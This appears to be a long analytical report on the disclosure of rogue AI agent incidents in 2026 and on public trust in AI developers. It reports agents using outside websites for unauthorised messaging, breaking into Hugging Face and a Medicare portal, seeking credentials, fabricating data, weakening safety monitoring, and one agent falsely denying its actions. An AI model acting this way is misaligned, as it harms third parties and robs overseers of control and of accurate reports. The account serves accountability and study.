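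Outside researchers found the messages in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters made the discovery public on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

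OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It first told Reuters that it couldn't respond to research it hadn't seen, because the reporters and researchers had refused to share the report in advance. That was a fair answer about the findings, but OpenAI could have said what it already knew about the wiki without seeing the report. The next day it confirmed the episode and acknowledged that it hadn't told the public, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the company still didn't say what it had known or when.

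OpenAI also argued that the wiki didn't belong in the August report because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. But that report has a section on attacks against OpenAI's own systems, which the company says played no part in the break-in and which it included to give a fuller account. It also describes an episode from May in an unrelated project. If officials had known about the wiki for weeks by 4 September, they probably knew before the report came out on 26 August and could have added a paragraph about it.

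By 9 September, six separate investigators or groups had shared their findings with Reuters or posted them online. Those Reuters interviewed agreed that agents had used more than ten other websites, and one group counted 23. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman describe the activity as closer to spam than hacking. Still, the person who runs DseWiki had spent hours cleaning up, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, said OpenAI hadn't been in touch.

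On 28 July, OpenAI had written that it would keep notifying the owners of services on which its agents had misused people's accounts. That promise may not have covered DseWiki, since anyone could edit it. But emailing Leitner would have taken almost no effort and revealed no secrets.

### Incidents that came out months later

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even a minor breach is a good reason for a government to check its systems, and Australia lost about three months when it could have been checking.

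On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that models hid mistakes, made up data, looked for login details they had no permission to use or put files on public websites. By 16 October 2026, the company had disclosed 19 incidents in all, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

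| Incident | When it happened | When it came out | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board inside OpenAI | From 12 May | 5 August | 12 weeks | OpenAI |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | 10 days | OpenAI |
| German wiki | From May | 4 September | About 4 months | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare portal | June | September (to the government) | About 3 months | |
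| First uploads to public websites | October 2025 | 16 September | About 11 months | OpenAI |

These figures probably make disclosure look faster than it is. Nobody can measure the delay for an incident that is still secret, and the ones that have stayed secret longest are missing from the table.

### Was the lack of a standard to blame?

OpenAI's explanation was that the industry had no standard for reporting "misalignment", meaning an AI system doing things its developer or user didn't intend. In its statement about the wiki, it said it was "past time" to define one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). When it published the six incidents, it also introduced a voluntary framework with its own deadlines. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency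 push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

No American law required OpenAI to report such incidents, and companies need some way to decide which ones matter. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July hacking tests alone. If it announced every small act of cheating, readers would have trouble finding the serious cases.

But OpenAI had no standard in July either, and it announced the Hugging Face break-in within a day of recognising its part in it. It published its framework only twelve days after Reuters exposed the wiki. It may have started work on the framework before then, but if a company can write its own rules that quickly, the lack of rules is a weak excuse for not disclosing an incident for months.

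The missing standard explains the older cases better than it explains the wiki episode, because officials were already discussing that episode. If nobody at OpenAI was responsible for deciding whether to publish a minor incident from October 2025, it could easily have stayed in an internal file without anyone wanting to hide it.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, OpenAI said that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

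*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also reported the researchers' account, which differed from the company's. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

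Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an investigation. If the three gave METR trade secrets that it didn't need, many companies would have dismissed them. If they told METR something relevant about the incident, OpenAI punished them for helping the investigation that it now cites as evidence of its openness. OpenAI gave no details about what they shared, so outsiders can't tell which it was.

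The dismissals could affect disclosure either way. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their departure, inside and outside the company, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. OpenAI's new framework relies on employees to report suspected incidents, and an employee who isn't sure where candour ends and a breach of trust begins may say nothing.

### California's lawsuit

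California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. At the end of September, his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had formally demanded information from the company, and on 16 November he sued.

California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and of misleading people about it. Attorney General Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation.

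According to California's complaint, OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI then obstructed the investigation by refusing to describe all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It says it received little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

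OpenAI had published 19 cases a month earlier, so the public may have known about fewer than a quarter of the total. The comparison is rough because the two counts may use different definitions, and one published case may cover several minor events. No court has ruled on the state's claims, so they remain allegations.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It pointed to its technical report, METR's investigation, its new framework and its stronger safeguards. The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, because a company that discloses incidents can look worse than one that hides them. But it is no defense against the charge that OpenAI withheld information from investigators who had asked for it.

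### Mathematics by the hundred

OpenAI was much less cautious about publishing mathematics. On 6 October, while still working through its old incidents, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

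About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026), a blog about this kind of mathematics. That is roughly 325 papers, which leaves nearly 400 without such proofs. Software checks every logical step of these proofs, so readers don't have to trust the author, the company or the model. The three withdrawals were less than half a percent of the total, and OpenAI made them promptly. But mathematicians who want to rely on a paper without a computer-checkable proof have to check it themselves, and OpenAI left them a great deal of work by releasing so many at once.

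Anthropic also published quickly. On 16 October, its model found the core of a new method for a famous logic problem, and the company posted *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) before the end of the month.

A company can publish a proof as soon as it has one, because a mistake in it rarely hurts anyone. An incident can involve other victims, or weaknesses that criminals could use until someone repairs them, so it's reasonable for disclosing incidents to take somewhat longer. But OpenAI was willing to publish 722 papers knowing that it might have to withdraw some. It could treat incidents the same way, announcing the basic facts and correcting them later, as it did on 21 July.

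### Disputes over credit

On 8 September, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. They proved that under a smooth outside force the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. A computer has checked the proof, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI that it is correct.

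The dispute is about where the idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool, but the company says Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) gives both accounts.

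OpenAI could have benefited from the pair's work without seeing it, because the rumours of a breakthrough that Ding mentions could have been enough to suggest that the problem was worth a lot of computing power. That isn't plagiarism, but the people who did the first work may still feel that something was taken from them. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a computer-checkable proof of blow-up without outside force, made with a lot of help from AI.

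A similar dispute followed OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. On 26 October, the company released a computer-checked proof that a basic version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

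In September, Anthropic said that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the agents more than the company suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them.

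To settle such a dispute, outsiders would need dated records of the prompts and of what the staff had heard, and they would have to trust the company to hand over all of them. A proof-checker wouldn't help, because it only checks whether a proof is correct. Researchers tell AI models about their unfinished ideas to work faster, but the company that runs the model may now be competing with them for the same discovery. Even if both companies' denials are true, a careful scientist might hesitate to type in an unpublished theorem.

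Mathematicians also disagree with the companies about who counts as a paper's author. OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, while thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans (*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

### The Fields medallists' objection

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems to test their models' strength. In their view, mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding.

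OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts less than four weeks later. That release shows what worried the medallists, because nobody can understand hundreds of new papers as fast as a company can post them. The objection is weaker when experts take the time to study one proof, as the committee did with Yang–Mills. A correct proof can also lead to understanding later, whoever or whatever found it, if somebody has a reason to read it. A company that only wanted to show its model's strength has little reason to read it, and mathematicians may have less reason too if others have already claimed the credit.

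### Haste, concealment or the time an investigation needs?

The five weeks between OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face and its full report were mostly well spent. The attack lasted several days and involved hundreds of agents, and even investigators with good access misunderstood parts of it at first.

Haste better explains what happened before the break-in. Staff let a test continue after the alarm in June, and restarted the hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. Nobody has shown that pressure to keep up with competitors led to these decisions. But Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that the company's models had improved faster than it expected and that its controls hadn't been good enough to catch such incidents. Fast research can therefore delay disclosure without anyone deciding to keep a secret, because a company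 can't report what it hasn't noticed or understood.

The argument that OpenAI concealed incidents is strongest for the wiki. According to Reuters' sources, officials knew about it for weeks without telling the public or the site's host. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had also written to ask whether OpenAI knew of any incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. None of this proves that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. Its executives were busy with a much more serious incident, and it did send a report on the wiki to the European Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report. But OpenAI didn't need to finish an investigation before confirming that its agents had written on someone else's website.

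In July and again in September, OpenAI said that it had found no other activity on the "severity or scale" of the Hugging Face incident. That may well have been accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that there was little else to report, when there were at least a dozen smaller incidents.

OpenAI did start disclosing incidents faster. In October it described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, without waiting for outsiders to find them. The disclosure was embarrassing because one agent had falsely denied what it did. This is some evidence that the company's habits had changed after the wiki, though OpenAI may also have come to expect that outsiders would catch it if it stayed quiet.

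### Whose trust suffered?

Governments' distrust is the easiest to document, because they acted on it. Besides California's lawsuit, 15 other state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the hacking tests until it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Officials don't usually ask a company to preserve documents if they are confident that it will tell them everything. However, politicians can have other reasons for attacking a technology company, and at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users.

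Some of OpenAI's staff lost confidence too. At least four people spoke to Reuters about the resistance to a wider investigation, and the three dismissed researchers made their complaints public. These are a handful of people at a large company, and employees who were satisfied with OpenAI's conduct had little reason to contact a reporter. Nobody has published a survey of the rest of the staff.

The events themselves show very little about what the general public thought. Volunteers called Swarmchasers began searching the web for traces of rogue agents and claimed to have found likely activity on at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of it was unconfirmed, and no one had yet traced most of the newly found sites to a company. These volunteers aren't typical of the public, so only polls can show what most people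 thought.

Hugging Face had more reason to be angry than anyone else, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for working with it. His statement, which OpenAI included in its first announcement, added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". OpenAI had told Hugging Face the same day it discovered that its agents were involved, but Leitner, whose wiki suffered far less damage, was still waiting to hear from OpenAI in September.

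The disputes seem to have damaged scientists' trust in the companies' fairness more than their trust in the models' ability. The Fields medallists and the Yang–Mills committee accepted that the models could do important mathematics, and mathematicians kept using them. By late November, according to Quanta, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

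## Does the pace of AI research make people distrust its developers?

The pace of AI research may make people distrust its developers, but the polls don't show that it does. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most distrust the leaders of AI companies. But trust in businesses' use of AI rose between 2023 and 2025, while AI was improving quickly, and several things besides speed could explain why it has slipped since. Experiments could give a clearer answer, but the two most relevant ones in this report are about vaccines.

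### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Two polling organisations interviewed Americans about AI in the last week of September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace. One was AP-NORC, a joint research centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast in the United States (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

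The other organisation, the Quinnipiac University Poll in Connecticut, asked people how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% trusted them "not so much" (29%) or not at all (45%), and only 3% trusted them a lot.

Pollsters had asked similar questions earlier in the year. In February, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 76% did not think businesses were "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI". Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 27% of adults in an annual survey with Bentley University said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

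| Poll | Date | Adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | Pace of AI | 63% too quick |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | US companies developing and using AI | 59% little or no confidence |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 March 2026 | 1,397 | Businesses' openness about using AI | 76% not enough |
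| Gallup | 2026 | | Businesses using AI | 27% some or a lot of trust |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 | Leaders of AI companies | 74% little or no trust |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 | Pace of AI in the US | 64% too fast |

The 74% and the 59% come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that developers lost the trust of 15% of the public between February and September. People answering a question about "leaders of AI companies" may think of Altman or Musk. A question about "businesses" also covers a bank that uses another company's chatbot. If the bank hides the chatbot from customers, the transparency result could get worse even if AI developers change nothing.

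The results on pace are also hard to compare. In February, 16% of people were unsure, and about 75% of the rest thought AI was moving too quickly. That is a higher share than in September, when hardly anyone was unsure. In a poll on 9–11 May, the figure was 71% (YouGov, 2026). So there is no sign that more people came to think AI was moving too quickly during 2026, although differences in the polls' wording could hide a small rise.

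Someone who says AI is developing too fast may want anything from a few new rules to a complete halt. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. Opinion may have changed between the polls, but the difference probably owes more to the answers on offer, because a person who would rather slow down may still support a pause if asked only about a pause.

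None of these questions was about research, most of which the public can't see. People have to judge the pace from new products, news reports and what happens at work, so a company could double the speed of its research without changing anyone's answer.

### Trust rose while AI advanced quickly

Gallup's survey, which has tracked trust in businesses' use of AI since 2023, offers rough evidence that fast progress does not always make people less trusting. Trust rose gradually for two years, to 31% in 2025, while AI companies went from GPT-4 to models that could reason step by step and browse the web for half an hour. It then slipped to 27% in 2026, still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

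The share who thought AI did more harm than good followed a similar course, falling from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025 and then rising to 39% in 2026.

These figures are good evidence against the simplest form of the claim. A weaker form could still be true, because speed may reduce trust while something else increases it by more. Familiarity with AI is one candidate, but it can't explain both changes in trust any better than speed can. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, and people may have found it less alarming than they had expected. But the share rose again in 2026, to 44%, and trust fell that year.

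It is plausible that people tolerate fast progress until it starts to affect their own lives, but it would be easy to explain any trend this way afterwards. Anyone who thinks people will accept only so much speed needs to say beforehand where the limit is.

The fall in 2026 was also "not a large decline", according to Gallup. Gallup's question is about businesses that use AI, and opinion of the companies that develop it could have moved differently. The closest comparison is from Gottfried and colleagues, whose question covers both groups. They found that 59% lacked confidence in US companies in 2024 and again in 2026.

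Another question does suggest that people became more negative about developers. In April 2025, 37% of adults told Quinnipiac that the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests. By March 2026, 47% said so. The share who felt that developers did represent them was only 5% both times, while the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%. It seems that few people trusted developers in this way to begin with, and that those who formed an opinion between the two polls mostly formed a negative one.

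Over a longer period, the timing counts against speed as the main cause of public worry. The Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned. By the following summer it was 52%. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, although AI has improved enormously. People may react strongly when a new technology suddenly appears and much less to how fast it improves afterwards. (Concern is not the same as distrust, of course. Someone can be worried about AI and still think that OpenAI or Google is doing its best.)

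### Jobs, data centres, politics and incidents

Fear of job losses is a fairly good fit for the decline in trust that Gallup found. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. In the same age group, trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. These changes were much larger than those in the population as a whole.

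Job worries and distrust match less closely in other groups. Among people aged 45 to 59, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by nine points, to 84%, but Gallup found that the loss of trust was concentrated among the young. According to Pew, the share of all adults expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Confidence in AI companies hardly changed over roughly the same period. So people can become more worried about jobs without trusting the companies less.

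Speed may also affect trust through fear for jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night. If they took 20 years to arrive, a driver of his age could retire first. When AI develops quickly, more people expect to lose their jobs while they still need them, and they may blame the companies for hurrying. If so, a researcher who treated fear for jobs as a completely separate cause would underestimate the effect of speed.

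The data centres that AI companies need have quickly become less popular. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two surveys, one in February and March and the other in June and July; 1,241 people took part in both. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, but the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance.

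People can therefore turn against what AI companies are building nearby, often for local reasons, without becoming gloomier about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use. Opposition had reached 72% by September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A company that builds data centres quickly gives people more to object to, even if its research is slow.

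Distrust of AI companies depends partly on politics. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in them. By February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. Both groups had seen the same companies release the same models at the same speed, so speed alone can't explain why their views moved in opposite directions.

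The change of president is a more likely cause. Over the same period, the share of Democrats who doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. Many people may judge AI companies partly by how well they get on with the president. But that doesn't explain Gallup's finding that Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest fall of any political group.

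Some of the distrust may have little to do with AI. In February, 67% of adults lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, more than lacked confidence in the companies. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither. People who expect little of any large institution probably expect little of AI companies too, however fast those companies work.

The break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 had little visible effect on these polls. In March, 55% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after a summer of news about rogue agents, 53% said so. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. The break-in also can't have caused the rise in the share who felt that AI's leaders didn't represent them, because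 that rise came first.

The incidents may still have done damage. Quinnipiac asked about AI companies in general, and people may have lost trust in OpenAI but not in its competitors. The incidents may also have affected Gallup's results, but its article doesn't give the months of 2026 in which the interviews took place.

### Does worry about pace come before distrust or after it?

AP-NORC and Quinnipiac interviewed different people, so their September results can't show whether people distrust AI companies because AI is moving too fast. Even if opinions about pace had nothing to do with opinions about AI's leaders, about 47% of Americans would hold both views, because each is so common (64% of 74% is 47%).

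Comparisons between groups are also inconclusive. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is developing too fast (76% against 54% in AP-NORC's poll) and to lack confidence in the companies, which fits the idea that the two opinions go together. Differences by age suggest the opposite. YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older people to think the pace was about right (28% against 18%), but adults under 30 have unusually little trust in businesses' use of AI.

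It is better to ask the same people about both the pace of AI research and their trust in its developers. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, came close to this in a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. They measured trust in the AI industry by combining three questions: how much people trusted AI companies, whether they thought the creators of language models put safety before profit, and whether they thought those creators could control their AI. They measured support for slowing AI down with three questions about public campaigns and government regulation.

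People who trusted the AI industry less tended to be more supportive of slowing it down. The correlation between trust and support for a slowdown was −0.41, a moderate link on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated and −1 means one always falls in step as the other rises.

A correlation like this has at least three possible explanations. The pace of AI research may make people distrust its developers. Or people may already distrust the developers, and so feel unsafe at a pace they would accept from someone else. Or a third factor, such as a belief that AI is dangerous, may make people worry about both the pace and the developers. In all three cases, worried people would tell a pollster that AI research was moving too fast and that they didn't trust its developers.

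Bullock and colleagues assumed that distrust makes people want a slowdown, which is the reverse of the claim that speed causes distrust. The correlation they found would be the same whichever was true.

They also found some support for the third explanation. After adjusting for people's backgrounds and their trust in government and in AI technology, they estimated that a fall of one standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) in trust in the industry went with a rise of 0.27 standard deviations in support for a slowdown. The figure fell to 0.14 when they also adjusted for how dangerous people thought AI was. Perceived danger had a much stronger link with support for a slowdown, at 0.49. About half of the apparent effect of distrust may therefore arise because people who think AI is dangerous both distrust the companies and want them to slow down.

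Fear of losing work can create a link between thinking AI is moving too fast and distrusting AI companies, even if neither view affects the other. Suppose that half of 1,000 people fear for their jobs. Of these, 80% think AI is moving too fast and 80% distrust AI companies. In the other half, both figures are 40%. Suppose also that within each half, people's views on pace are unrelated to their trust. Among the 600 people who think AI is moving too fast, 400 (67%) would distrust the companies, compared with 200 (50%) of the other 400. A pollster who didn't ask about jobs would find a 17-point gap and might well conclude that the pace of AI caused it.

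Interviewing the same people several times would help show whether worry about pace leads to distrust. If people who thought AI was moving too fast in February had lost more trust in developers by July than others who had trusted them equally in February, that would suggest that the worry came first. Repeated interviews are practical, since 93% of the people in Annenberg's spring survey answered again in the summer, but the Annenberg surveys included no questions about pace or trust in developers. Even if trust did fall in this way, fear for jobs or a change of government could have affected both opinions, one slightly sooner than the other.

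People can also think AI is moving too fast because they trust a developer. In September, Amodei said publicly that companies had to slow down. Someone who believed him would probably have told AP-NORC two weeks later that AI was developing too fast, and might have thought better of Anthropic for admitting it.

All of these surveys are American. If people in another country trusted companies that were developing AI just as fast, speed alone couldn't be enough to cause distrust. But that country would probably differ from the United States in its government, newspapers and recent economic growth. Any of these could explain the difference in trust, so comparing countries would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

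### Would people take a vaccine developed in a hurry?

Experiments can separate cause from effect because the researcher decides who reads what. Researchers had a good reason to study speed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US government was trying to produce a vaccine far faster than usual through its Operation Warp Speed programme.

Hursh, Strickland and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Public Perceptions on Vaccine Acceptance Using Behavioral Economics*, recruited Americans in June 2020 through a website that pays people to do small tasks. They analyzed answers from 534 people after excluding 112 others whose answers were inconsistent. Each person read, in random order, about two imaginary vaccines, one developed in 18 months and the other in six. Both were free and approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. For each vaccine, people said whether they would take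 it if it reduced the risk of going to hospital by 100%, 90% and so on down to zero.

At 50% effectiveness, 68.8% of people would take the standard vaccine and 58.8% would take the fast one. People wanted the fast vaccine to be about nine percentage points more effective before they would accept it.

But the two descriptions differed in more than speed. The standard vaccine had been through a "standard and rigorous" evaluation, with all three phases of human trials. For the fast one, the FDA had "relaxed some of its strict evaluation criteria". People who refused the fast vaccine may have objected to the weaker testing rather than the six-month timeline. Because the two always appeared together, the result can't show how much each contributed, a problem researchers call a confound.

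To find out, the researchers would have needed four vaccines rather than two. Here are two imaginary sets of results for people's willingness to take each one:

| Vaccine | If relaxed criteria matter most | If speed matters most |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months, usual criteria | 69% | 69% |
| 18 months, relaxed criteria | 61% | 67% |
| 6 months, usual criteria | 67% | 61% |
| 6 months, relaxed criteria | 59% | 59% |

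Hursh and colleagues tested only the vaccines in the top and bottom rows, where the two columns are the same, so their ten-point difference is consistent with either column or anything in between.

The researchers sensibly chose this wording to imitate the news coverage of that spring, when many people suspected that a vaccine developed quickly would be developed carelessly, and they warn that the description may not match the real programme. The experiment is therefore a good test of how people respond to a vaccine with a reputation for being rushed. It doesn't show what would happen if a company worked fast and could convince everyone that it hadn't skipped any steps.

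People's existing attitudes mattered more than how the vaccine was described. Among those who had received a flu vaccine in the previous three years, about 71% would take the fast vaccine at 50% effectiveness, compared with about 42% of the others. That 29-point gap is nearly three times the difference in willingness to take the fast vaccine and the standard one.

A few weeks later, Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020) used a different method in *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*. They showed 1,971 adults five pairs of imaginary vaccines and asked them to choose one from each pair, or neither. The vaccines differed in seven features, including how well they worked, where they came from and who recommended them. The researchers set each feature at random so they could estimate its effect separately from the other six.

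One feature was the type of approval. Some vaccines had full FDA approval, and others had only an emergency authorisation, which lets people use a promising product sooner. Emergency authorisation made people three percentage points less likely to choose a vaccine. Other features had larger effects:

- raising effectiveness from 50% to 90% added 16 points;
- coming from China rather than the United States took away 13;
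- a recommendation from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, added nine points compared with one from President Trump.

The choice experiment avoids some of the problems of the earlier one, because a hasty approval didn't always come with the same effectiveness or side effects. But it doesn't test the speed of development, since it gave no development time for any of the vaccines. An emergency authorisation also suggests weaker evidence, not just a faster decision. Kreps and colleagues explained that the regulator "reasonably believes" the product "may be effective", which sounds less certain than full approval. So even the three points may come partly from doubts about the evidence.

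The three-point and ten-point figures aren't directly comparable. People in the choice experiment had to consider seven features and might hardly have noticed the type of approval, while those in the other experiment read two paragraphs that drew attention to how each vaccine was made. Both studies used paid online volunteers and imaginary vaccines, so some people might have behaved differently at a real clinic.

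Neither experiment measured trust. People may trust a vaccine's maker but refuse the vaccine because they fear needles, or distrust the maker but take it because the disease is worse. Similarly, 49% of American adults were using chatbots by February 2026, up from about a third in 2024, although most adults lacked confidence in the companies. Sales figures are therefore a poor guide to what the public thinks of a developer.

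There is also reason to expect people to be less tolerant of speed in AI. In 2020, thousands of people were dying of COVID-19, so the need for a fast vaccine was obvious, and those who didn't want it could usually wait. The benefits of getting the next AI model three months sooner are much less obvious. And people can't avoid AI's effects on their jobs or electricity bills by choosing not to use it.

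### How to test the effect of speed on trust in AI

An experiment on AI could avoid confounding speed with safety by varying them separately. Researchers could describe an imaginary AI company to several thousand people. They would tell a random half that the company released its latest model two months after the previous one, and the rest that it took eight months. In a second, independent random split, they would tell half the people that the company completed every safety test it had promised, and the rest that it skipped some.

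Everyone would then rate the company's competence, honesty and regard for people like them. The researchers should keep these ratings separate because speed could affect them in opposite ways. Some people might think that a company that releases a good model so quickly must be very competent, but must also care more about beating its rivals than about them. If the researchers asked only one general question about trust, the two effects could cancel out and speed would seem to make no difference.

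If people lost trust only in the company that skipped tests, a developer could work as fast as it liked and keep the public's trust, as long as it did the tests and people believed it had. If they also lost trust in a fast company that had done every test, better testing wouldn't be enough, and the company would have to slow down or give a good reason for hurrying.

News about real companies rarely separates faster work from less careful checking. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Readers learned both that the company was moving faster and that it might be checking less, so anyone who trusted OpenAI less afterwards could have been reacting to either.

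## Does disclosure make people trust a developer more?

Disclosure can increase trust, but it doesn't always. In experiments, people trusted health authorities more when the authorities admitted a vaccine's drawbacks, and a drug company did better when it reported its own fault than when an agency exposed it. But people who admitted using AI in their work lost some trust. There seems to be no published experiment on how the public reacts when a frontier AI developer discloses a risk or an incident, so any answer for developers has to be inferred from cases like these.

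### Why O'Neill doubts that transparency restores trust

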